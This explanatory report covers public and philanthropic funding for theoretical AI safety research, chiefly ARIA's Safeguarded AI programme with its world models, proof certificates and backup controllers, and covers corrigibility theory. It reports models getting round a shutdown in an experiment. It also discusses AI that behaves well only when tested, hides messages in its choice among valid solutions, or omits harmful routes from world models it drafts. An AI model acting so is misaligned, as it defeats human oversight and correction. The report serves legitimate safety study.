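# Government and science-philanthropy funding for theoretical AI safety research

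## The funders, the kinds of theory, and what counts as agent-theoretic

Theoretical AI safety research mainly produces definitions, models, theorems, algorithms with proofs, or impossibility results. The wider field of AI safety studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Much of that work is experimental, with researchers training or probing a model and reporting how it behaved. Theoretical work long depended on private donors, but since 2023 governments and science philanthropies have also begun to fund it. Science philanthropies are private givers that fund research through open calls and expert review, as research councils do. The main programmes belong to two British public bodies, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), and to an American charity, Schmidt Sciences.

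Some of this theory covers general questions about agents, such as what makes something an agent, what goals it has, and how it reasons. How much of the new money funds work on these questions depends on who picks the projects and which work one counts as agent-theoretic.

### The three funders

ARIA funds high-risk, high-reward science. It was legally established in January 2023, according to the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023) from its sponsor, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Parliament allocates the money and the minister hands it over. The UK government limits the minister's other involvement to a few essential functions, such as appointments and national security. The June 2025 Spending Review gave ARIA at least £1 billion. Each programme depends heavily on one person, its Programme Director. For Safeguarded AI, the £59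 million programme on mathematical guarantees for AI, the director was David "davidad" Dalrymple and is now Nora Ammann, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Under ARIA's selection rules for the programme's machine-learning strand, at least three other experts score each full proposal in the first phase, but no reviewer can advance or reject one. The director weighs the scores, proposes a portfolio and defends it at an internal meeting, and the chief executive approves the result. An unusual project can therefore win funding because the director believes in it, but it is also at risk if the director or the plan changes.

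AISI is a research organisation inside DSIT. Its large grant programme for this kind of work is the Alignment Project, launched in July 2025. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that AISI leads the project and a coalition pays for it. The backers listed in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* include Canadian and Australian government institutes, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and several philanthropies. ARIA and Schmidt Sciences are also listed, so adding up the three funders' totals risks counting some money twice. AISI's own researchers review the short first-stage applications and help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. A panel independent of the researchers who helped then assesses the full proposals, and a Selection Board decides. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says each backer may also score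 applications by its own criteria, which makes it harder to tell whose preferences the final list reflects.

Schmidt Sciences is a non-profit that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024 and fund. Its *FAQs* describe it as a subsidiary of the couple's Fund for Strategic Innovation. It grew out of the science work of an earlier Schmidt venture, Schmidt Futures. It doesn't accept unsolicited proposals, so theorists have to wait for a suitable call. Staff and outside reviewers judge applications together, and the 2026 call listed fit with Schmidt Sciences' research agenda first among the criteria. That agenda concerns frontier AI systems, the most capable models of the day. The first round, announced in Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), sought methods for testing and evaluating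 large language models. Theory fits such a programme when it helps with testing or evaluation.

### Four kinds of theory

People in the field tend to divide theoretical AI safety research into narrow categories. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of a survey of AI safety research, lists nine lines of work, most of them about agents, with four to ten papers each. A coarser division by subject matter works better for tracking funding, partly because the funders also support kinds of mathematics missing from that list.

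Formal modelling and verification means describing a system and its surroundings mathematically and then proving that the system stays within limits. Mirco Giacobbe's project at the University of Birmingham, one of the theory projects in ARIA's *Funded projects*, is on "supermartingale certificates". A basic certificate gives every state of the system a number V, which is zero or more everywhere and at least 1 in every unsafe state. If, from any state, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its current value, then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of V. If V starts at 0.01, the risk is at most 1 per cent however long the system runs. A checker can establish this by confirming the conditions on V, without simulating the system's future. Giacobbe's project concerns such certificates for temporal logic, a language for requirements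 that play out over time, such as that a robot must always get back to its charger.

The theory of training and generalisation covers what a learning process will produce and how the result will behave on new inputs. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford have an Alignment Project grant for work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Current optimisers find good models, but it is hard to predict which of the many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford method, Energy Conserving Descent, follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict and steer, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The grant also pays for tests at scale, so the project combines theory with a good deal of experiment.

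In a third body of work, on oversight and incentives, researchers treat the AI system as one party in an arrangement and look for rules that would make it behave well. Much of this work is called scalable oversight, which means methods for judging AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, also grantees of UK AISI, apply mechanism design, the mathematics of choosing rules so that self-interested parties act as the designer wants. Part of their project concerns memory. A developer can make an AI system forget, which no employer can do to an employee, so developers can use rules that economists of human institutions had no reason to study.

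Agent theory studies agents in general rather than a particular system or arrangement. Among the theory projects in Safeguarded AI, the clearest example is Vanessa Kosoy's Learning-Theoretic AI Safety, which ARIA funded and now lists as closed. Kosoy seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that is broad enough to cover both humans and the AIs people would want, and precise enough to define what it means for two such agents to be aligned.

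### Three questions about agents

A theorem that begins "let an agent have goal G" can't be applied to a trained neural network until someone shows that the network has a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines attempts to detect goals from a system's behaviour or inner workings and concludes that no objective measure is possible. On this view, a goal attribution tells you how well a certain formal model fits the system. *A Matter of Time* (2026) treats goal-directedness as a property of the system itself. It counts an autonomous organisation as goal-directed if it tends to maintain, recover or generate the conditions of its own survival, so a target assigned by a designer isn't enough. The two accounts would probably disagree about a chess program, which does nothing to keep itself in existence, although "it is trying to win" predicts its moves extremely well.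 The disagreement matters for safety because, if goals are only good descriptions, a test for hidden goals can still be useful, but it is a test of predictions, and a different description might fit just as well.

How should an agent reason about a world that contains it? Textbook reinforcement learning keeps the agent outside its environment; actions go in, observations come out. The ideal agent of this tradition is AIXI, a mathematical construction that no computer could run. It spreads its belief over every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate ever more closely from below, and it acts so as to get the most expected reward. The proofs about how well it does assume that the true environment is somewhere in that collection. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) sets out how the assumption fails. No program can approximate AIXI itself in the required way.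 An environment with a second AIXI in it therefore lies outside the collection, and the guarantees lapse. (AIXI might still do fine there. There is just no longer a proof that it will.)

One repair is to start with the agent inside. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as a universal computer, able to run any algorithm, and the agent as one of the computations it runs. The paper then describes the agent's capabilities through the string of its inputs and outputs, using algorithmic complexity:

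K(x | y) = the length of the shortest program c for which U(c, y) = x

Here U is the reference computer, y is the program's input and x is its output. Unusually, the environment serves as U, so the world the agent runs in also sets the scale for measuring the agent.

The question with the most obvious practical stakes is when an agent would let people correct it. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues described a property they called corrigibility. According to Thorstad's summary in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops. Elliott Thornley's narrower 2024 version requires the agent to shut down when someone presses a button, to neither prevent nor cause the pressing,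 and to otherwise pursue its goals competently.

Thornley proved that these demands are hard to meet together. Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 4, and the button has a one-half chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone and a one-tenth chance if it interferes. Leaving the button alone is then worth 7 to the agent and interfering is worth 9.4, so it interferes. An agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. The general theorem rests on six assumptions about the agent rather than these particular numbers, for instance that its preferences are transitive and that it likes higher chances of better outcomes. Thorstad leaves five unchallenged and points out that some natural replies deny the other, that the agent cares only about the outcome and not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad also objects more broadly that arguments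 for existential risk require agents that resist shutdown precisely when their actions would lead to catastrophe, and an agent that gave enough weight to human welfare might well stop in those cases.

There are also positive results. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), an agent wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. If it thinks a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10, going ahead is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a human who knows the answer and will stop a bad plan is worth 6, so the agent waits. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the agent must already be trying to serve the human, which is itself a hard open problem. The paper instead offers a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. *The Oversight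 Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues in which even an aligned agent can resist shutdown because it and the human know different things. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses that harder version of the game and proves corrigibility from a small set of utilities, without requiring the agent to be unsure what people want.

Experiments on the same worry fall outside theory, even when the subject is closely related. Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose study Thorstad discusses, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. The result applies to those models under those instructions, and clearer instructions changed it a good deal.

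### A rule for sorting projects

A project is agent-theoretic in the strict sense if its main question is about agents in general. The wide sense also includes projects that build formal tools for describing agents, even if their main question is about something else. The word "agent" in a title doesn't show whether a project qualifies, since engineers now use it for any language model that can operate software.

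A hypothetical proposal might aim to find every decision problem in which an agent with a given type of preferences does not interfere with its off switch. This proposal is agent-theoretic in the strict sense because the question involves no particular model, product or training method, and the answer would hold for anything with those preferences.

Suppose a team proposes to build an algebra for connecting systems, so that engineers can work out the behaviour of the whole from the behaviour of the parts. The proposal mentions power grids and hospital supply chains, and one of its three work packages is to formally define an agent as a system that chooses outputs using a model of its surroundings. The project fails the strict test because its main question is how systems compose, but it passes the wide one because a tool for describing agents is among the things the team has promised to build.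 If the proposal had only mentioned agents as another example alongside power grids and supply chains, it would have failed both tests. People could reasonably disagree about cases like this, which is why there are two counts.

### Who paid before

Before 2023, agent theory got most of its money from individual donors and from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good. Figures for agent theory alone are hard to find, and the closest guide to scale is a later, much broader estimate. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects of every sort in 2024, only part of which can have gone to agent theory. (Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder.) The same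 article called the Alignment Project's opening £15 million ($20 million) a meaningful addition to this funding, though small next to ARIA's £59 million for Safeguarded AI.

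## How ARIA's mathematical world models are meant to guarantee safety

Of the three funders, ARIA started with the most definite idea of what it needed theory for. Dalrymple, the first director of Safeguarded AI, wanted AI systems to meet the kind of quantitative safety standards that people already expect of aircraft and nuclear plants. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) set out the general approach and named it. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ammann.

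They argue against relying on tests because a test can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safety rules within a day. Even a clean record is evidence of future safety only if conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. A capable AI might also behave well because it notices that it is being tested. Their alternative is to calculate the risk from a mathematical model of the environment where the system will work.

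### From world model to backup controller

ARIA's 2024 thesis proposed several uses for AI, including balancing a regional power grid. The work starts with a world model, a formal description of how the relevant part of the world changes and how the AI's actions affect it. For the grid, the model covers demand, weather, power lines, storage and little else. In ARIA's plan, engineers and AI assistants would write the model together. Language models would pull figures from spreadsheets and technical drawings, turn scientific papers into equations and propose changes, and people would review each change as programmers review code. People have to be able to read the model because every later step depends on it being correct.

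Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have audited the whole model, and at level 4 there is a proof that it faithfully simplifies the laws of physics. One system can mix levels, for example by using a higher-level model for its own sensors than for the people it deals with.

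Next, the people whom the system affects decide what it must not do and how much risk they will accept. Their decision becomes a specification, a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable. ARIA's example is an upper limit on a probability:

P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control who would not have come to harm had it done nothing) < 0.0001

To evaluate this, the model runs twice with the same random events, such as storms and surges in demand, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. If a storm cuts off a hospital in both runs, the AI is not held responsible, even if it could have kept the hospital supplied. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch another definition, in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative would have led to a better one. Under this definition, failing to supply the hospital is a harm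 if the default is that hospitals have power. Both formal definitions are reasonable, but they classify a fairly ordinary case differently, so someone has to choose between them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want a specification that an AI could, at least in theory, satisfy completely. Once it had done so, the AI would gain nothing by optimising further, unlike an AI given a goal to maximise.

An AI then proposes a controller and a proof certificate, a mathematical object that shows the controller meets the specification in that world model. Finding a certificate may take an enormous search, but checking one is quick, and Dalrymple and colleagues think a few hundred lines of human-written code would be enough for a checker. A gatekeeper runs the checker and lets the controller through only if the certificate is valid.

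This division of labour has a drawback, which ARIA explained to applicants. Machine learning can reach false conclusions, so the learned part of the system must always produce a certificate for the symbolic part to check. But nobody can guarantee that the AI will find a certificate whenever one exists, so the gatekeeper will sometimes reject a safe controller that the AI couldn't prove safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and ask for at least level 8 where people need strong guarantees. ARIA later loosened this standard of proof for its machine-learning strand, accepting level 7 as well in a revised version of the first thesis. A level 7 estimate would become correct if the computation ran forever, but it has no bound on its error at the time someone has to make a decision.

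Everything so far assumes that the world model is right, so the design adds another layer in case it is wrong. A monitor compares incoming measurements with what the model allows. If they disagree, a simpler backup controller takes over and steers the system to a safe state, because just switching off a power grid or a car on a motorway could itself be dangerous.

In the black-box simplex architecture, which ARIA cites as one way to do this, a verifier checks before each of the main controller's actions whether the backup controller could still return the system to safety afterward. If the verifier can't show this in time, the backup takes over. The previous check has already shown that the backup can recover from that point, so safety follows by induction. The proof doesn't depend on the main controller's long-run behavior, so the main controller can be a neural network that nobody understands.

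A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ takes a policy π (the AI's rule for choosing actions) and a world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1. A verifier V computes or bounds that number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if V(π, m) lies within a range people have declared permissible. Much of the new mathematics comes from letting m return a set of distributions instead of a single one.

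### When nobody knows the odds

ARIA says probability alone is not enough because some sets of possibilities have no natural probability distribution. A weather service can forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain and be right about 30 per cent of the time, but many of the things that matter to safety have no such figure and no neutral way to choose one. Computer scientists handle these cases with nondeterminism, which lists the possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities.

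ARIA asked for models that combine the two in its call for theory proposals, and suggested credal sets as a baseline. A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of distributions in the set is also in the set. A system passes only if it meets the specification under every distribution in the set, so the result depends on the distribution under which it performs worst.

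Suppose a controller fails at each step with a probability somewhere between 0.01 and 0.02, and nobody can say more than that. It will run for ten steps, and the stakeholders will accept at most a 15 per cent chance of failure. An engineer who takes the midpoint, 0.015, gets

1 − 0.985^10 = 0.140

and approves the controller at 14.0 per cent. (Treating every rate in the interval as equally likely also gives 14.0 per cent.) At the top of the interval the risk is

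1 − 0.98^10 = 0.183

or 18.3 per cent, and the controller fails. The evidence gave no reason to prefer 0.015 to 0.02, so the approval depended entirely on the engineer's choice of a midpoint.

The team could still get the controller approved by having it rechecked after eight steps, which would lower the worst case to 14.9 per cent. Better measurements that lowered the top of the interval to 0.016 would have almost the same effect over the full ten steps.

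The worst-case figure can carry a certificate. Give each situation a value, where n is the number of steps left:

V(safe, n) = 1 − 0.98^n
V(failed, n) = 1

From the safe state, the controller fails with probability p and otherwise stays safe with n − 1 steps left. The expected value after the step is therefore

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (1 − 0.98^(n−1)) = 1 − (1 − p) × 0.98^(n−1)

Since p is at most 0.02, 1 − p is at least 0.98, so the right-hand side is at most 1 − 0.98^n, the value before the step. The expected value therefore never rises and, as with the supermartingale certificates in Giacobbe's project, the probability of failure is at most the starting value, 0.183. The certificate would satisfy a 20 per cent limit but not the 15 per cent one.

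A checker can confirm this with twenty comparisons. The expected value is linear in p, so it only has to test p = 0.01 and p = 0.02 at each of the ten steps. For example, with ten steps left, the value is 0.1829, and the expected value after the step is 0.1746 at the lower rate and 0.1829 at the higher. The bound holds even if the failure rate varies within the interval from step to step. The certificate has to count steps because a controller with at least a 1 per cent chance of failing at every step will eventually fail. The simplest supermartingale certificates don't count steps and limit the risk for all time.

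If the true rate is 0.05, the certificate is still valid mathematics, but the real risk is 40.1 per cent. A monitor that detected only failures would be little help, since about six runs in ten would finish without one. It would need to detect other signs, such as a temperature or voltage that should be impossible under the model.

### One language for many kinds of model

A real grid is much harder to describe than a single failure rate. Differential equations describe how voltages change. Engineers model goods and business processes with queues and delays using Petri nets, in which tokens move between places. A Markov decision process describes choices with uncertain results, and games describe several parties who each choose for themselves. Each has its own notation and specialists, many of whom don't know the others' work. ARIA wanted a single language in which people could write and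 combine all of these, along with probabilistic programs and neural networks.

ARIA wanted the theory strand to produce a "meta-ontology", a framework in which users define their own kinds of object, rather than a single list of the things in the world. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis bases this choice on the view of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who holds that hand-built knowledge of the world is endlessly complex and that designers should instead build general methods for finding it. The framework had to allow infinitely many states, including continuous quantities such as temperature. The only restriction was that the space of states be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover it. The number line is σ-compact because the intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on cover it.

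The language had to support several ways of combining models. One system might switch between modes, as a grid does between normal running and emergency. Two systems might run side by side with matching values at their boundary, such as the current between a battery and a power line. Or one model's output might set another's parameters. In ARIA's example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity. The language also had to express when a simple model is a sound abstraction of a detailed one, meaning that the simple model allows everything the detailed one can do. When someone edits one component, only the affected part of the proof should need redoing.

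Participants at ARIA's first workshop, in December 2023, raised an open problem with combining the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a program flips a fair coin and also picks heads or tails by some completely unknown method. If the pick comes first, the chance that the two match is exactly one half. If the coin flip comes first, the pick might depend on it, so the chance of a match could be anything from 0 to 1. The result therefore depends on the order of two lines of the program that never refer to each other. In technical terms, the monad, the rule for chaining uncertain steps together, is not commutative. Programmers expect to be able to reorder independent lines, and anyone assembling a large model from parts needs this even more. The workshop's suggestion was to name the unknowns in a way that would bring the mathematics closer to causal models.

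ARIA also wanted to allow for partiality, where a model gives no answer because a calculation never ends or because its assumptions contradict each other. In 2021, Matteo Mio and colleagues had published a structure from the theory of programming that combines probability, nondeterminism and partiality. Kosoy and Alexander Appel had independently found much the same structure in their work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that builds beliefs from sets of probability distributions. Dalrymple asked whether the two could be unified.

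ARIA bet that category theory could unify all of this. Category theory studies objects and the maps between them, especially how those maps combine. One of its notations is the string diagram, in which boxes stand for processes and wires for what passes between them. Joining two boxes end to end means the output of one feeds into the other, and placing them side by side means they run in parallel. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA points out that Petri nets, electronic circuits and compilers' internal representations of programs are all diagrams in the categorical sense, so one framework could represent them.

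Combining models is attractive for safety because the proofs about them might combine too. Suppose a battery stays cool as long as the grid's demand on it stays moderate, and the grid keeps its demand moderate as long as the battery stays cool. Each proof assumes what the other proves, so joining them without circular reasoning requires a theorem. If such theorems hold for a wide class of systems, an operator who replaces the battery has to redo only the battery's proof. Another of the workshop's open questions was whether proofs for the parts can be combined into a proof for the whole system.

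ARIA compares its most ambitious hopes to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the mathematics behind most modern databases. The comparison is fair about the kind of contribution, but it also shows the limits, because Codd's model let people store and query data reliably without ensuring that the data was true.

### Objections to the method

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and rules, not to the physical world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool could guarantee that the program wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but it couldn't guarantee a successful landing or rule out a failure caused by a defective transistor in the lander's computer. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent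 of the risk on Mars missions, so such proofs would not address the other 80 per cent.

Ammann replied to Dickson and others in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), arguing that a model must be sound to support a guarantee, meaning that all its predictions are true, but need not be exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 can be sound without predicting the actual temperature. For the same reason, complete data on starting conditions isn't essential.

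Dickson and Ammann disagree most concretely about viruses. Dickson thinks that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. A leading effort in 2022 simulated one minimal cell for 20 minutes. Ammann would instead compare each protein that the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. That test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it doesn't require simulating a body. It seems to work well for viruses that have to enter cells by themselves. But Dickson also mentions sequences that someone inserts into a cell with gene-editing tools. A test for cell entry would miss those, because even an overcautious model covers only the routes to harm that its writers thought of.

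Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time thinking directly about what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also account for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is 99 per cent for ten steps and 37 per cent for a thousand. Somebody also has to estimate ε, which is no easier than showing that the model matches reality.

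Dalrymple and colleagues also make the bolder argument that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because a safety guarantee has to cover every route the AI could take, while the AI needs only one route of its choosing to work once. People also might not be able to understand the model the AI uses.

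In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic called it "risible" to think that anyone could build sound approximations that are also useful. The worry is that a model broad enough to allow for surprises will prove nothing. In the worked example, widening the interval so that the failure rate might be as high as 0.1 raises the worst case to 65 per cent. A commenter on the same post asked how anyone would write a sound approximation of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to treat human behaviour as nondeterministic, so that the proof has to hold for every behaviour in a given set. That works if the set can be small, as it might be for drivers at a junction. Ammann doesn't recommend the method for chatbots, and thinks it best suits areas with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains. This is a significant limitation,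 because many of the worries about advanced AI concern systems that talk to people.

Even with a perfect model, the specification might be wrong. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, where no rule about true and false content will capture the harm because a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that measurable stand-ins for it tend to break down once a powerful system optimises against them. Ammann answers that a specification can mark which states of a particular system are off limits without capturing everything people value, and that in the simplex design the main controller only has to stay in states from which the backup can recover. This is convincing for a power grid, because engineers already agree on what a safe frequency is. It helps less where nobody can say what state the backup should restore.

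Dickson also accused the method's supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the framework doesn't depend on such a promise, because a specification can include probabilities of harm. The certificate in the worked example, for example, allows an 18.3 per cent chance of failure.

The remaining objection is about scale. Hatfield-Dodds calls the weights of AI models "completely intractable to reason about", and counts a model with a few billion parameters as very small. ARIA's theory call asked for a language that could handle a network of a hundred million parameters, well under a tenth of that size. One way round this is to extract the algorithm that a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove the code correct, as Max Tegmark described in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. The talk's example was a network that adds numbers, which Tegmark called a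 toy example. The other way is to leave the network alone and check its proposals, as the simplex architecture does.

Proofs about ordinary software have also taken a lot of work, and ARIA acknowledges that the effort has scaled poorly with the size of the system. Verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel have nonetheless withstood sustained attack in trials on real vehicles, including a helicopter. ARIA expects AI to reduce the effort. In early 2025 Ammann could point to AI provers whose success rate on a standard benchmark had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year, and provers have improved far beyond that since, which weakens this part of the sceptics' case. Dickson had anticipated this progress, though, and argued that the hard work lies in writing the model and the specification, where better provers don't help much. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up that work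 too, by drafting parts of models and generating counterexamples that expose gaps. Such help is plausible, but a proof checker can't confirm that a model or specification is right, as it can with a proof.

### A guarantee that ignores what the AI wants

The twenty comparisons in the worked example come out the same whether the AI that wrote the certificate wants to help its owners, wants to deceive them or wants nothing. The method is meant to work this way. Dalrymple and colleagues don't assume the AI was built in any particular way, and a guarantee can hold even if nobody can interpret the AI's workings. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* describes the aim as getting highly trusted outputs from AIs that people don't fully trust. The method doesn't require finding out what the AI secretly believes, but someone does have to work out how the terms of the formal model correspond to things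 in the world.

This makes agent theory much less urgent. A funder who expects the gatekeeper to work doesn't need to settle whether a neural network has goals or whether attributing goals to it is just a good way to predict its behavior. Corrigibility also matters less, because the backup controller takes over whether or not the AI would have agreed to it. The approach is closer to building a secure container and getting useful work out of the AI inside. Ammann says outright that it is not meant to solve agent foundations, the basic theory of agents, or to change a powerful AI's goals.

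Agent theory still has a place in the method, mostly in describing the world outside the container. A grid has customers, traders and other automated systems, so its model needs to include games between them. Dalrymple noticed that the mathematics of credal sets also overlaps with Kosoy's. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification could come from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the family of models that includes the off-switch game. The verifier would then check that the AI is provably beneficial to the person it works for. This approach would require a theory of how people's behaviour reveals what they want. Under the rule for sorting projects, the method therefore gives ARIA several reasons to fund tools that describe agents (the wide sense) but few to fund answers about agents in general (the strict sense).

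A dishonest AI could still hide a message or a harmful side effect in its choice among valid solutions. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique, which would leave the AI only one bit of influence, whether to give the answer or decline. A power grid has countless acceptable schedules, so engineers would have to add tie-breaking rules until only one remained, or settle for limiting how much information the choice can carry.

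The safety guarantee could also fail at the world model, because AI helps to write it. An assistant with bad intentions could leave out the route by which it meant to cause harm, and every later proof would still succeed. Dalrymple's plan limited these assistants to roughly human ability and had people review every change, while the AI that produced controllers and proofs could be much stronger. ARIA dropped its machine-learning strand in 2025, but the programme still relies on AI to draft models and specifications. In the 2026 thesis, ARIA concedes that how much it can get out of AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are", and lists as an open question whether the most capable models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

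## How ARIA's theory money was spent and redirected, 2024 to 2026

ARIA funded the theory behind its common modelling language first, because most of Safeguarded AI depended on progress in that work. In its theory call of 11 April 2024, ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and estimated that a second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026, would cost £1.9 million. These amounts total £5.4 million, about 9 per cent of the programme's £59 million.

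### The 22 theory projects

ARIA asked each applicant to pick a subproblem that the best overall plan might well need solved. Applicants had to define it with criteria precise enough for a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs line by line, and explain how the work differed from what they would have done without ARIA. The first phase was exploratory. In the second, the researchers would converge on one solution, and a single lead author would write it up as a "dissertation-length" definition of the languages for the rest of the programme to use.

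ARIA planned to judge progress through a confidential survey, held twice a year, in which the funded researchers would rate one another. It wanted to know whether other teams were using a project's results, whether the project was using theirs, and whether anyone outside the programme was excited about it. ARIA hoped the answers would approximate each project's Shapley value, which in game theory is the average amount a member adds to a group's result across every order in which the members could have joined. A good theorem that no other team needed would probably score low.

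ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards, but it lists 22 theory projects. Its archive has only one past call for theory, which suggests that all 22 projects were funded through that call. If they shared £3.5 million equally, each got about £159,000 for the first year, which might pay for one or two researchers. Under the original plan, each would have got £219,000 to £350,000. Two of the project leads are independent researchers, and three work at universities in Tallinn and Pisa.

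Going by their titles, the projects fall into five groups. The table gives the project leads and ARIA's labels from late summer 2026.

| Subject | Active | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and certificates | Abate; Calinescu; Giacobbe; Komendantskaya and Atkey | Gogioso; Silva; Yoshida |
| How systems combine | Bonchi; Capucci; Corfield; Gambino; Myers | Master and Mihejevs |
| Probability in programs and diagrams | Rajani and Orchard; Sobocinski; Staton | Kammar; Zanasi |
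| Particular kinds of world model | Hadzihasanovic; Kavvos; Rosas | none |
| Learning theory | none | Kosoy |

The verification group includes Alessandro Abate's work at Oxford on certifying AI agents and Stefano Gogioso's on faster calculations for checking neural networks. Most of the projects on how systems combine use category theory. In the world-model group, Alex Kavvos at Bristol studies event structures, which describe a system by listing which events must come before others and which rule each other out. Some projects could belong to two groups. For example, Pawel Sobocinski's probabilistic logic is also a language for specifications.

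Fifteen projects were still active and seven had closed, though ARIA doesn't say why. First-phase grants ran out in September 2025, so a closed project may have finished its work, lost the competition for more money or never entered it. Eight of the nine projects on combining systems and on kinds of world model continued, compared with seven of the other thirteen. The difference is roughly what one would expect if ARIA was narrowing its effort to a single modelling language, but with so few projects it could easily be chance. Kosoy's project, the only one on learning theory, closed, so the strand no longer covered that subject.

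### Where the rest of the £59 million was going

Theory was one of the cheapest strands, while the largest single award, £18 million, was for machine learning. In February 2025 ARIA offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams for infrastructure and interfaces, meaning the software to implement the theorists' language and the screens people would use to work with it. ARIA mainly wanted software companies with strong mathematicians or designers, and it hoped for fast GPU implementations of some fairly exotic constructions from category theory. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for the sociotechnical call, *ARIA*, lists £3.4 million for two to six teams over up to 18 months. That strand studies how the people affected by a system should agree on its specification.

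| Strand | Announced sum | Share of £59m |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, both phases | £5.4m | 9% |
| Infrastructure and interfaces | £14.2m | 24% |
| Sociotechnical | £3.4m | 6% |
| Machine learning | £18m | 31% |
| Left for applications and anything else | £18m | 31% |

These figures are ceilings and estimates from ARIA's funding calls, so actual spending could have been quite different. ARIA's spending plan also changed in late 2025.

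### The machine-learning award

The £18 million was for one organisation to build the AI that drafts world models, searches for proofs and trains controllers. ARIA wanted a British non-profit with world-class security. A company or university couldn't host the work directly, but could set up an affiliated non-profit to do it. Applicants could write up to ten pages about their technical plans and up to forty about the organisation. They also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA had already offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to prepare proposals. The deadline was 1 October 2025.

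ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed, in about September unless it had extended the deadline. Dalrymple explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview published on 28 November. The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, were consistent with this. Many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to fund now seemed likely to be developed without it. Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that the most likely outcome was to select no team at all. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed on a call soon afterwards.

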